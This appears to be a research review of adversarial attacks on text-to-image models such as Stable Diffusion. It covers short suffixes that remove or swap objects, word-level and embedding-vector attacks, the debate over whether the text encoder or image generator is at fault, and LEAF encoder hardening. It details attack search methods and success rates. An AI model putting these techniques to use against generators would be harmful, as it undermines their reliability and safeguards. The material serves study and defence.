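The successful suffixes again contain words related to the target. "Fiercely buick solved belonged" turns a bird into a car, and Buick is a make of car. Yang and colleagues present "rwby migration reed mone", which turns a car into a bird, as four tokens unrelated to birds. Each token on its own still produced cars. But birds migrate and many live among reeds, so the combination may be easier to explain than they suggest. They also report that appending the target's name does not work, which fits the evidence that a suffix must remove the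 original object as well as add a new one.

### Why one direction is easier than the other

Shahgir and colleagues used sentences with more context and had lower success rates. Using five tokens from the full vocabulary against Stable Diffusion 2.1, they replaced the named object in 26.4% of attacks on their 100 hand-written pairs and 18.9% of attacks on 1,000 pairs derived from MS-COCO captions.

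A program built the larger set by replacing the first noun in each caption with a substitute from a language model. Some of the resulting pairs are poor tests. For example, "Herd of zebras" and "Images of zebras" describe the same picture, so an attack can hardly produce an image that matches one but not the other. Such pairs may explain some of the gap between the two rates.

Success depends heavily on which object is the original and which is the target. Shahgir and colleagues made ten attempts in each direction.

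| Original and target | Success | Success in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Horse to swan, swimming in a lake | 90% | 0% |
| Fish to turtle, in an aquarium | 90% | 0% |
| Cabin to backpack, on a mountain | 90% | 20% |
| Dog to light bulb, drawn on a blackboard | 80% | 0% |
| Man to woman, reading in a library | 70% | 50% |
| Dragon to knight, with a treasure chest | 0% | 0% |

Shahgir and colleagues found almost no correlation between the attack's success and how much more natural the target sentence was than the original (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is higher when a sentence is less likely according to a language model. For example, a sentence about a swan swimming in a lake is more natural than one about a horse doing so.

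A better predictor was what the model does when the noun is missing. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the noun with a padding token, giving "a ___ swimming in a lake", and compared the embedding of this blank sentence with those of the two full sentences:

Δ₂ = cos(*H*(target), *H*(blank)) − cos(*H*(input), *H*(blank)).

Δ₂ is the baseline distance difference. It is based on the idea that Stable Diffusion has a default object for each setting, and that a target close to the default should be easier to produce. The default isn't always the object a person would guess; for "a ___ in an aquarium", it is a turtle rather than a fish.

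The sign of Δ₂ in the published results does not fit the formula. A target closer to the blank has a higher cosine similarity with it, so Δ₂ should be positive for easy targets. But the average success rate was 40% when Δ₂ was negative and 12% when it was positive. Δ₂ was +0.05 for changing a turtle into a fish, which never worked. The reported values are most likely differences in distance, as the name suggests, so a negative value would mean that the target is closer.

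The formula as printed is also the search score of the blank sentence when both weights are 1. If the target is closer to the blank than the original is, erasing the original noun already moves the search towards the target. This would help explain why some replacements are so much easier than others. For a favourable pair, much of the replacement may be suppression, with the default appearing in place of the suppressed content.

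The other useful predictor was the target's base success rate (BSR). If Stable Diffusion rarely produces "a dragon guarding a treasure" when prompted for it directly, a suffix is unlikely to make it do so. Shahgir and colleagues combined the two predictors and counted a BSR of at least 0.9 as high.

| BSR of the target | Target closer to the blank? | Success, hand-written pairs | Success, MS-COCO pairs |
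|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| High | No | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| Low | Yes | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| Low | No | 4.7% | 8.7% |

The success rates of about 5% and 60% come from small groups of 19 and 27 pairs, respectively. On the larger set, the same two groups have the lowest and highest rates, but the range is much narrower. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave a similar range on the hand-written pairs, from 6.2% to 55.3%. Within the hand-written set, the correlation between Δ₂ and success was only moderate, at −0.39, so Δ₂ is better for identifying promising groups of pairs than for predicting whether a particular attack will succeed.

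### Does the default fill the gap?

If a default object helps with replacement, it might also predict what appears after a short string removes something. For the snake prompt, the default would be whatever Stable Diffusion usually draws for the blank in "A snake and a ___". If that is a person, removing the young man could be difficult, or could produce a different person. If it is a second snake, the attacked pictures might contain two snakes.

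Shahgir and colleagues did not test this. One reason to doubt it is that the blank sentence leaves out the noun, while an attacked prompt still contains "man" with its original vector. One could test this by generating many images from the blank sentence and comparing what appears beside the snake with what appears in the attacked images. The comparison would need to count bare backgrounds separately, since suppressing the man may leave only scenery.

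### Which words resist

Colours are difficult to replace. Shahgir and colleagues failed every time they tried to turn a red car blue, and had little success swapping a white swan and a black one. They found other adjectives easier to replace, and could often swap "sapling" and "towering" when describing a tree, or "roaring" and "sleeping" when describing a lion, in at least one direction.

Shahariar and colleagues extended the comparison to six parts of speech. For each, they took 20 MS-COCO captions and wrote five one-word changes per caption, which gave 100 pairs. They attacked Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ten-token suffixes. In a second version, they barred the target word and fragments of it from the suffix.

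| Part of speech | Example of a change | Success, any token | Success, target word forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | Car to motorcycle | 65% | 51% |
| Proper noun | Santa costume to Halloween costume | 40% | 31% |
| Adjective | White swan to black swan | 29% | 24% |
| Verb | Standing to lying down | 15% | 12% |
| Numeral | Three apples to five | 13% | 11% |
| Adverb | Running quickly to slowly | 3% | 1% |

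These rates look much higher than those of Shahgir and colleagues because Shahariar and colleagues made five attempts per pair and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. If every attempt had an independent 19% chance of working, 65% of pairs would succeed at least once. The noun result is therefore compatible with the 18.9% in the earlier study.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the order of the six categories because CLIP evaluated the images, and it had done this poorly in the earlier tests. Two people also checked 15 pairs from each category, and their results for the unrestricted attack gave the same order, from 87% for nouns to 7% for adverbs.

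A low success rate doesn't always mean that the encoder resisted the attack. Stable Diffusion often draws the wrong number of objects even without an attack, and people who checked the numeral attacks found that most images matched neither the original number nor the target. For adverbs, a still picture of someone running quickly may look much like one of someone running slowly. Comparing each category's success rate with its BSR would separate the generator's limits from resistance to the suffix.

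Shahariar and colleagues offer another explanation based on critical tokens, their term for the tokens a suffix needs in order to work. They replaced suffix tokens with end markers in every combination and checked the resulting images. Noun suffixes averaged 7.8 critical tokens out of ten, and adverb suffixes averaged 9.0. They argue that a change is harder when more tokens have to work together.

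The numbers support this only weakly. Adjectives needed an average of 7.9 critical tokens, almost the same as nouns, but succeeded less than half as often. The adverb average comes from just three successful suffixes. Each combination was also judged on a single image, so an unlucky seed may have made some tokens look critical when they were not.

Attempts to turn a car into a motorcycle often produced a picture containing both, and attempts to turn a white swan black could leave it partly white and partly black. Shahariar and colleagues call this content fusion. Yang and colleagues used their detector to count the same problem. The suffix adds the new content, but the original word is still in the prompt and continues to affect the image.

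None of this establishes which words a short string can suppress, because Zhuang and colleagues targeted only things named by nouns, such as bicycles and lakes. Suppressing "red" in "a red car" would be a different task, because the car still has to be some colour.

### Subjects that disappear without gibberish

Ordinary words can make an object disappear too. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that changes or adds words while leaving the name of the main subject intact. In one example, the prompt "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produces a feather shaped like a fish.

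The attack learns a probability for every possible word at each position it may change. At each of 100 steps, it samples a prompt from these probabilities, generates an image, and classifies the image with CLIP. It then adjusts the probabilities to make the classifier less likely to recognise the subject. Two further terms in the objective keep the prompt fluent and close to the original. The attack requires full access to the image generator, unlike a query-free attack.

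Du and colleagues tested it on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The short prompts were "A photo of" plus the category name, and the long ones were descriptions written by ChatGPT.

| Prompts | Success, random words | Success, searched words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Long | 41.4% | 81.2% |

Random words did nearly as well as the search on short prompts, so the 91.1% success rate is weak evidence that the search works. The long prompts provide much better evidence. An attack counted as a success whenever the classifier failed to put the right category first, so the object could be missing, blended with another, or badly drawn. Du and colleagues do not report how often the classifier failed on clean images.

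From the successful prompts, they identified four patterns:

- **Generation speed.** Some objects take shape earlier in the denoising process than others. Changing "peak" to "peafowl" in a description of a mountain produced a peafowl and no mountain. Du and colleagues propose that the faster object claims the outline and leaves no room for the slower one.
- **Similar outlines.** Objects with similar rough shapes can merge, as the salmon and feather did. When Du and colleagues began with the salmon prompt and switched to the feather prompt after about eight steps, they got much the same picture. Switching to "a magician" did not produce a magician.
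- **Double meanings.** "A photo of a bat" usually shows the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" shows sports equipment. Adding "traitor" to "warthog" produced military vehicles, perhaps because Warthog is also the nickname of an attack aircraft.
- **Word position.** In a description of clogs, changing "footwear" near the beginning to "pistol" produced a pistol. Changing "Dutch" near the end to "pistol" left the clogs in place.

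Du and colleagues found these patterns by inspecting cases, and they don't report how many of their successes fit each one. Later work on unattacked prompts gives some support to the first pattern. In *Dominant vs. Dominated*, Jeong and Lee (2025) studied prompts such as "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster", for which Stable Diffusion reliably draws the castle but rarely a coaster.

They scored each image by asking a vision-language model five yes-or-no questions about each concept:

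dominance = 100 × *C*₁(5 − *C*₂) / 25,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the numbers of "yes" answers for the dominant and the missing concept. Five for the castle and one for the coaster gives 80. Jeong and Lee collected 300 prompts on which Stable Diffusion 1.4 repeatedly scored above 36. The problem persisted in newer generators, with 85% of these prompts still above the threshold on Stable Diffusion XL and 67% on PixArt. Because they selected the prompts for this failure, the figures don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

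Jeong and Lee attribute the dominance to training images that look alike. Photographs of Neuschwanstein show the same white towers, while coasters come in many shapes and colours. To test the idea, they trained Stable Diffusion on new concepts using sets of 120 photographs, some nearly uniform and others more varied. Concepts learned from more uniform sets tended to be more dominant over the concepts they were paired with.

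They also found that the concepts start competing early. At the first denoising step, the dominant concept's token already received the most attention in a key group of layers for 253 of the 300 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and for 162 on version 2.1. Attention to the other concept tended to fall over the next few steps. Like Du and colleagues, they found that the first steps matter, but they attribute a concept's dominance to the training images instead of to speed alone.

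"-08" names no object that could displace the young man in this way. But the man and the snake compete for space in the picture, and the suffix might still favor one over the other. Comparing the attention to "man" and "snake" over the first few steps, with and without the suffix and on the same seeds, would test this.

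## Where the weakness lies: text encoder or image generator

When "-08" removes the young man, the error could arise in either of two networks. The text encoder may produce an embedding that no longer describes a man, which the denoising network then draws correctly. Or the embedding may still describe him, but the denoising network fails to draw him. *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* attributes the weakness to the text encoder, as do Xia and colleagues, who call the fragility of CLIP's encoder the fundamental cause.

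The main argument for blaming the text encoder is that Zhuang and colleagues chose their suffixes without running the image generator, and those suffixes still changed the pictures far more than random characters did. So a few characters can change CLIP's output substantially, and that change often affects the picture. But text can only affect the picture through the embedding, so every successful suffix has to change the embedding, whichever network is at fault. A denoising network that is too sensitive to small changes in its input would be just as easy to attack this way.

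To tell a fault in the text encoder from one in the image generator, researchers need to know what an embedding means without generating an image from it. They usually measure its cosine similarity to the embeddings of other sentences, but this similarity is only loosely related to what the image shows.

### What the WALL-E test rules out

Robots appeared in the bicycle picture when `E$9\'` was added to the prompt, which looked like an accidental reference to *WALL-E*, but plainer references to the film barely changed the CLIP score. Zhuang and colleagues tested this on one prompt, with ten images per version. If scores varied as much as in the main experiment, each average is uncertain by about 0.01. The searched suffix lowered the score by 0.076, which is much too large to be chance, but the differences between the other versions could easily be due to chance.

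A stray "E" after "wall" is therefore not enough to explain the robots, but the test doesn't show whether the text encoder or the denoising network produced them. Robots are specific and recognisable, which suggests that the suffix moved the embedding to a region that the denoising network associates with robots. Comparing the attacked embedding with that of "a robot against a brick wall" would test this. A high similarity would mean that the encoder had encoded the prompt incorrectly, and a low one would point towards the denoising network. The embeddings of all four altered prompts would be useful here, but the published results include only their image scores.

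### Does CLIP ignore word order?

Shahgir and colleagues explain part of the weakness by describing CLIP as close to a bag of words, an idea they take from Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2022). Such an encoder mostly blends the words together, including a string added at the end of a sentence, whereas one that used grammar well might detect that the string has no role in the sentence.

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski et al., 2023) provides some evidence. Its method, SAGE, searches for inputs that make a generator fail, including ordinary English prompts. The paper compares Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP encoder, with DeepFloyd, which uses the large language model T5-XXL. The table shows the percentage of images that human judges rejected.

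| What the prompt requires | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|
| Linking a noun to a verb | 90.4 | 26.5 |
| Linking a noun to an adjective | 91.5 | 31.4 |
| Telling subject from object | 78.9 | 42.6 |
| Handling a word with strong visual associations | 73.3 | 38.6 |
| Showing certain actions | 66.3 | 50.1 |

For "a cat drawing a flower", Stable Diffusion produced a drawing of a cat and a flower. Every word affected the image, but the image didn't show the relation between them. DeepFloyd did best on the two kinds of prompt that depend most on grammar, as one would expect if the text encoder were responsible for such errors.

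The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If the prompts came from a search for failures on Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd had an advantage because the prompts weren't chosen to make it fail. When Liu and colleagues searched each generator separately, they found failing prompts in 59.8% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 52.1% on DeepFloyd, by human judgement. The two generators also have different denoising networks, so the encoder isn't the only possible cause of the difference.

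CLIP doesn't ignore word order completely. Stable Diffusion 2.1 treats "a cat fighting fish" as a request for a fighting fish, and 97% of the images have no cat. That misreading depends on "fighting" coming right before "fish". Liu and colleagues also found that the last word of a prompt tends to dominate, whereas in the clogs example from *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, a word near the beginning had more effect than one near the end. Neither result would be possible if order made no difference.

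Hsieh and colleagues (2023) have since criticised common tests of this ability as "hackable", meaning that a model can pass without having the skill. This is a reason to distrust good scores, but a poor score still suggests that the model lacks the skill.

Yang and colleagues found another feature of CLIP that could help an adversarial suffix work. They put "cat", "dog", "bird" and "person" into 100 sentence templates and encoded the resulting 400 prompts. In a two-dimensional map of the text vectors, prompts with different subjects were mixed together. Among 12 prompts whose distances they measured, changing the subject moved the text vector by at most 1.8, while changing the template moved it by at least 7.3. In the generated images, by contrast, pictures of the same subject were close together.

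So the subject accounts for only a small part of CLIP's summary vector. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right object in about 98% of unattacked images in the same study, so its denoising network can evidently pick out the subject. The network also receives a separate vector for the word "cat", and these word vectors may differ much more between subjects. If the network relies on small differences in the embedding, a suffix that shifts the whole vector slightly could hide the subject. The weakness would then lie in how the two networks work together.

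### A vector that overrides the prompt

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues provides the strongest evidence that the weakness is not only in the encoder. They added a single vector to "A photo of a cat" and adjusted its numbers until the generator stopped drawing cats. For some attacks, they also chose what should appear instead, such as a car.

The search starts with a vector of zeros and runs for up to 250 steps. At each step, it generates an image and scores it with several image classifiers, one of which uses only outlines. The method then follows the gradient from that score back through the denoising network and changes each number in the vector slightly, keeping it between −2.5 and 2.5. Liu and colleagues then generated 100 new images with the finished vector and counted the attack as successful if more than 80 were wrong.

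By human judgement, the search succeeded in 87.5% of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 84.2% on DeepFloyd and 88.0% on GLIDE, an older generator. Random vectors never succeeded. Some vectors also worked on prompts with other subjects and different wording.

In the best-known example, the altered cat prompt always produced a car, though its embedding had a similarity of 0.742 to "A photo of a cat" and only 0.546 to "A photo of a car". Adding the word "car" often produced a picture of both a cat and a car. Liu and colleagues conclude that they are "indeed attacking the diffusion process", since the text still seems closer to a cat than to the car in the picture.

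The paper is inconsistent about this conclusion. In the same discussion, it says that the result exposes how sensitive current language representations are, and it recommends better training for CLIP. It also doesn't give the similarity between the ordinary cat and car prompts, which is needed to interpret the two similarity values. Sentences that share a template are very close together in CLIP's text space, so this similarity could well be above 0.742. If it were 0.85, for example, the altered prompt would be further from "A photo of a cat" than an ordinary request for a car is, and it would be hard to say that the embedding still meant "cat".

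It is also unclear whether the added vector goes through the text encoder. The paper calls it a token embedding, which usually means an input to the encoder, but the equations appear to add it to the encoder's output. If it enters after the encoder, the attack acts entirely on the denoising network, probably because the new vector takes attention away from "cat". If it enters before, the encoder may have spread its effect to later positions, and both networks could contribute.

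The result also provides little evidence about typed suffixes. An attacker who types a suffix is limited to CLIP's fixed vocabulary, while the SAGE search can set every number in the vector freely. Liu and colleagues say that the resulting vectors are usually far from those of real words, so the denoising network was probably never trained on anything like them. It may handle such vectors badly without mishandling the embedding of "-08", which comes from ordinary characters.

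### Objects that disappear without an attack

SAGE also searches for starting noise that causes failures, without changing the prompt. With some noise, Stable Diffusion turns "A photo of a cat" into a natural-looking scene with no cat. Most of the noise patterns it finds pass statistical tests for ordinary random noise, so they could come up in normal use.

To measure how often this happens by chance, Liu and colleagues chose five objects they knew to be fragile: an umbrella, a basketball, a car, a unicycle and an alp. With random noise, the object was missing or wrong in 2.7% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% from version 1.5 and 50.5% from GLIDE.

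The prompt embedding is the same for every seed, so the encoder can't explain why one seed gives a car and another an empty road. A clean picture with a missing object therefore doesn't prove that the encoder failed. Liu and colleagues attributed such pictures to the encoder when they compared generators on difficult actions. Stable Diffusion tended to produce attractive pictures without the main object, while a third of DeepFloyd's pictures contained all the objects but in strange forms.

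The two explanations may also combine. A suffix could weaken the evidence for the young man in the embedding, so that he disappears on seeds where the denoising network was already close to leaving him out. Running several different suffixes on the same 100 seeds would test this. If the man disappears on the same seeds each time, the denoising network plays a large part in the failure. If each suffix removes him on a different set of seeds, the details of the embedding matter more.

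### Following a concept through the model

Another approach is to find where in the model a concept is represented. Zhang and colleagues examined both the text encoder and the image generator after running replacement attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They first checked whether CLIP classified each attacked prompt as describing the target. The attacks succeeded on 21.8% of all attacked prompts, but on 66.9% of those that CLIP assigned to the target.

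This supports the encoder explanation for replacement, because the generator often draws the target when the encoder's output resembles it. However, a prompt appears to count as a success if even one of its ten images shows the target. A third of the prompts that CLIP classified as the target therefore failed in all ten images, so the denoising network doesn't always draw what the encoder's output resembles. CLIP was also used to classify the images, which may have exaggerated the match between the two networks.

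Zhang and colleagues then looked at the denoising network's attention maps. For successful attacks that added one word, they could recognise the target in the first map 83.6% of the time. The suffix therefore takes effect almost immediately, which fits Jeong and Lee's finding that competition between concepts starts in the first step. But Zhang and colleagues looked only at successful attacks. If the target were visible just as often in failed ones, the map would do little to explain why an attack works. We also can't tell from an early effect which network is at fault, since attention depends on both the text vectors and the denoising network's weights.

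Research on concept erasure gives a different kind of evidence. Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, retrain only the text encoder so that prompts with an unwanted concept produce embeddings like those of similar prompts without it. They report that this suppresses the concept in both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5. Their method relies on the inequality

*R*(with) ≤ *R*(without) + *d*/2.

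*R*(with) is the probability that a picture shows the concept when the prompt asks for it, and *R*(without) is the probability when the prompt doesn't. The distance *d* measures how well a classifier can tell the embeddings of these two kinds of prompt apart. Suppose the concept appears in 1% of pictures when the prompt doesn't ask for it, and the best classifier flags 55% of the embeddings that should contain the concept and 50% of those that shouldn't. Then *d*/2 is 0.05, and the concept can appear in at most 6% of pictures when the prompt asks for it.

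The inequality holds for any denoising network because the network can't treat two prompts differently if their embeddings are the same. It therefore shows that changing the encoder is enough to remove content, but not that the encoder causes accidental removals. Earlier erasure methods could also remove content by changing the denoising network.

Farashah and colleagues also cite a study that found visual attributes concentrated in a few parts of the text encoder but spread widely through the denoising network. That would make the encoder a convenient place to disrupt an attribute, but errors don't necessarily start where the model stores the information.

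A more direct test is to replace one network and keep the other. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced the text encoder with versions trained to resist small edits, the same image generator followed the original captions better under attack. This is good evidence that the encoder contributes to the weakness, at least for edits inside the prompt.

### Do suffixes work on other generators?

If a suffix exploits a peculiarity of one text encoder, it should fail on a generator with a different encoder. Consistent with this, Shahgir and colleagues' replacement suffixes did not transfer between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, and neither version's suffixes worked on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's 2023 image generator. The researchers give no success rates for these tests.

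They conclude that training data probably plays the main role, because the encoders of versions 1.4 and 2.1 have "the same architecture and parameter count". This premise appears to be wrong. Both encoders are transformers, but version 1.4 uses the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while version 2.1 uses that of OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. The number of weights in a standard transformer layer is about 12 times the square of the vector length, so the layers contain roughly 85 million weights in the smaller encoder and 302 million in the larger.

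Two networks with the same architecture and training data can still represent a sentence differently if they start from different random weights. The two versions of Stable Diffusion also have different denoising networks. To isolate the encoder's role, researchers would need to test a suffix on several generators that share an encoder but not a denoising network.

Yang and colleagues got very different results with MMP-Attack, which appends four English words. The table gives the percentage of images with each outcome, including on the generator they built the suffixes for.

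| Built for | Tested on | Old object gone | New object present | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 92.0 | 87.2 | 81.8 |
| 1.4 | 2.1 | 72.3 | 62.2 | 50.4 |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 95.2 | 91.0 | 86.4 |
| 2.1 | 1.4 | 71.3 | 74.9 | 66.8 |

The suffixes are weaker on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on 1.4, but more than half of the attacked images from 2.1 still show a complete replacement. Removal carries over better than replacement. In 21.9% of the attacked images from 2.1, the old object is gone and the new one hasn't appeared, compared with 10.2% on 1.4.

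### Meaning as an explanation for transfer

These suffixes may work on both versions because they contain words that any encoder trained on web captions is likely to have learned. Yang and colleagues list all 20 suffixes for each generator. Every suffix that produces a dog names a kind of dog, such as "chihuahua", "terrier" or "mutt". Those that produce a car include words such as "buick", "coupe" and "oldsmobile", and those that produce a knife include "dagger", "bowie" and "gerber", a brand of knives.

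The bird suffixes are a useful exception. All four built for version 2.1 name a bird, either "tern" or "finch". Only two of the four built for version 1.4 name one, both using "tit". Three of those built for 1.4 contain "rwby", the title of an animated series, which doesn't appear in any suffix for 2.1 and looks like a peculiarity of the older encoder. If suffixes transfer because of their meaning, those that depend on "rwby" should do worse on 2.1 than those that name a bird. The published transfer results are averages over all 20 pairs, so they don't show whether this happened, but suffixes built for 2.1, with their plainer bird names, transfer better overall.

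The suffixes also work when the original object changes. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Yang and colleagues tested each suffix on the three other possible original objects. The average success rate was 68.5%, and one suffix for producing a person, "hall actor transitions denzel", reached 99.0%. One would expect this if the suffix mostly describes the new object and overrides whatever comes before it.

Meaning can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes of Shahgir and colleagues also contain meaningful words and did not transfer. The prompts may account for the difference, since "A photo of car" has no setting for a suffix to preserve. The two groups also measure success differently, with Yang and colleagues counting individual images and Shahgir and colleagues normally using a majority vote. Running both sets of suffixes on both sets of prompts would show which difference matters.

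The results for DALL-E 3 are even harder to compare. Yang and colleagues show two successful attacks on it but give no success rate. DALL-E 3 also rewrites a prompt before generating the image. If a prompt asks for a photo of a knife and then adds "terriers staffers portrait django", the rewriting step might reasonably turn it into a request for a dog. The resulting picture would be weak evidence about either the image generator or its text encoder.

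If the meaning explanation is right, strings such as "-08" should transfer poorly, because they contain no word that two encoders would both have learned. Zhuang and colleagues tested their strings only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Shahgir and colleagues reproduced the removals on the same version. Neither study reports trying a keyboard-character suffix on a generator with a different encoder.

### The encoders of newer generators

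Many newer generators combine several text encoders. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a study of how to recover the prompt behind an image, lists the encoders in several widely used models.

| Generator | Text encoders |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L |
| SDXL Turbo | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-G |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-G and T5-XXL |

The 2023 attacks exploited CLIP ViT-L, which is still one of the three text encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.5. The same suffix should therefore disturb that part of the newer generator's input in the same way. But the denoising network also receives the outputs of the other two encoders, which may still represent the young man.

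An attacker can target more than one encoder at once. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion XL by searching for character edits that lowered the average similarity across its two CLIP encoders, and the resulting images matched the original captions less well. A second CLIP encoder is therefore not enough to stop small text changes from working. But these edits changed the caption's own words. Suppressing content with a suffix is harder because the suffix leaves "man" in place for both encoders.

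T5 could make suppression easier or harder. It learned from text alone and, in the SAGE comparison, seemed to handle grammar better than CLIP, so a meaningless string may disrupt it less. But T5's encoder is bidirectional, so a suffix can change the vector for "man" itself, whereas in CLIP a suffix can't alter the vectors of the words before it. The SAGE attack worked almost as well on DeepFloyd, which uses T5, as on Stable Diffusion 2.1. A T5 encoder therefore doesn't protect a generator from an added vector, though five typed characters might not have the same effect.

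Stable Diffusion 3.5 would be a good model for testing this because its three encoders can each receive different text. A researcher could give "A snake and a young man -08" to CLIP ViT-L and the prompt without the suffix to the other two, then repeat the test with the suffix going to each of the others in turn. If the man disappears only when all three encoders receive the suffix, the extra encoders protect the prompt. If he disappears when only CLIP ViT-L receives it, the denoising network is failing to use two good descriptions of him.

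## Making text encoders more robust

If the text encoder is part of the problem, developers can retrain it without changing the denoising network. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this with Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning (LEAF), which trains the encoder to give a prompt with a changed character nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean prompt. The retrained encoder can then replace the old one in Stable Diffusion, because clean prompts should still produce embeddings that the denoising network can use.

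### The training objective

Write *f*₀ for the original encoder, *f* for the copy in training, *S* for a clean caption and *S*′ for an edited version of it. Training aims for

min over *f* of Σ (max over *S*′ of |*f*₀(*S*) − *f*(*S*′)|²), where *d*(*S*, *S*′) ≤ *k*.

The sum runs over the training captions. *d* is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. For example, changing "man" to "m!n" takes one edit. The main training runs use *k* = 1.

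The inner maximization searches for the edit that moves the embedding furthest, and the outer minimization adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce that distance. Because *f*₀ stays fixed, giving every caption the same vector would not minimize the distance.

In this formula, *f* produces one vector per caption, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives 77. The objective therefore doesn't directly constrain most of the generator's input, and only tests on images can show whether the benefit carries over.

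### Finding the worst edit quickly

A caption of *n* characters can be edited in 2*n* + 1 places, which are the characters themselves and the gaps before, between and after them. "A snake and a young man" has 23 characters, so it has 47 places. With 95 possible characters at each place, that allows about 4,500 single edits, too many to try for every caption at every training step.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a shortcut called Charmer. It puts a space in each place in turn, keeps the 20 places where this does the most damage, and tries every character in each of them. For the snake prompt, this takes about 2,000 encoder runs per edit. To make a second edit, Charmer repeats the search on the edited text. On film reviews, it changed a BERT classifier's label in 100% of attempts, with an average of 1.5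 edits.

During training, LEAF uses a version of the attack that takes less compute. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions in the caption and keeps the position where the embedding moves furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. Every caption takes 100 encoder runs, whatever its length, so a graphics card can easily process a batch of captions together.

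To compare the two attacks, the researchers trained a small CLIP encoder with each for one pass through the data. They then tested the encoders on AG-News, a collection of news items on four topics. CLIP assigns each item to the topic whose example picture best matches the text. The last column shows accuracy when Charmer changes one character in each item, considering 20 possible positions for the change.

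| Attack used in training | Seconds per batch of 128 | Accuracy, clean text | Accuracy, one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer, 20 places | 118.19 | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Charmer, 1 place | 15.17 | 76.4% | 60.2% |
| LEAF, 50 tries | 3.23 | 76.6% | 59.8% |
| LEAF, 20 tries | 1.83 | 76.9% | 58.3% |

LEAF with 50 tries gives up less than half a percentage point of accuracy under attack. Full training goes through 80,000 captions 30 times. At these speeds, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and nearly 26 days with the stronger version of Charmer. The version of LEAF with 50 tries, which the researchers went on to use, is only 4.7 times as fast as the fastest version of Charmer, although the paper describes LEAF as an order of magnitude faster.

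### What the encoder gains and loses

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14. With an image encoder hardened against altered pixels, this CLIP model's accuracy on AG-News under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.2% (the paper's introduction gives 63.3%). With the ordinary image encoder, it rose from 44.7% to 60.1%. The second comparison is more relevant to image generators, which don't use CLIP's image encoder. Accuracy on clean text hardly changed, from 74.4% to 73.9%.

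These results depend on the rule against edits that create new English words. Without it, training would push the embedding of "beer" towards that of "bear". The researchers measured the damage by using CLIP to match ImageNet photographs to category names. Accuracy started at 74.7% and fell to 72.6% with the rule and 65.5% without it. With two unrestricted edits, it fell to 53.3%. The embeddings of different category names had moved closer together, so the encoder was worse at telling them apart.

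Unrestricted training made the encoder slightly harder to attack, with 66.3% accuracy on edited news compared with 63.2%. But an encoder that ignores small spelling changes will also miss some changes in meaning.

### Results on images

The researchers put the hardened encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL and attacked them with Charmer, using the whole-prompt cosine as the search score. They ran the attack separately on the original and hardened encoders, so the hardened ones were tested on edits chosen specifically for them. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, come from a separate CLIP model that compared the images with the clean MS-COCO captions.

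| Edits | SD 1.5, original | SD 1.5, LEAF | SDXL, original | SDXL, LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

LEAF only slightly reduces performance on clean prompts and helps at every edit distance. Three edits against the hardened encoders do about as much damage as two against the originals. Four edits still cut the score of the hardened Stable Diffusion 1.5 by about a third.

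In examples with two edits, the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew a footballer instead of a bear, a lizard instead of a woman on skis, and a gun instead of a group of people. The hardened version usually drew something closer to the requested subject.

The advantage is less consistent with a single edit. On captions from Flickr30k, another photo collection, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 30.37 with LEAF and 30.72 without it. It scored higher with LEAF only at two edits, with 28.43 against 27.71.

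LEAF improved the embeddings far more than the images. After one edit to an MS-COCO caption, the cosine similarity between the edited and clean captions' embeddings was 0.866 with the hardened encoder and 0.559 with the original, but the images scored only 0.43 points higher. This may be because LEAF trains the summary vector, while the image generator also uses the vectors of individual words, including the misspelled ones.

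### Would LEAF stop a suppressing suffix?

The suffix "-08" adds four characters to the snake prompt and "C63RR" adds six, counting the space before each. LEAF trains on one character edit and the image tests stop at four, so neither covers the full length of a five-character suffix like "C63RR".

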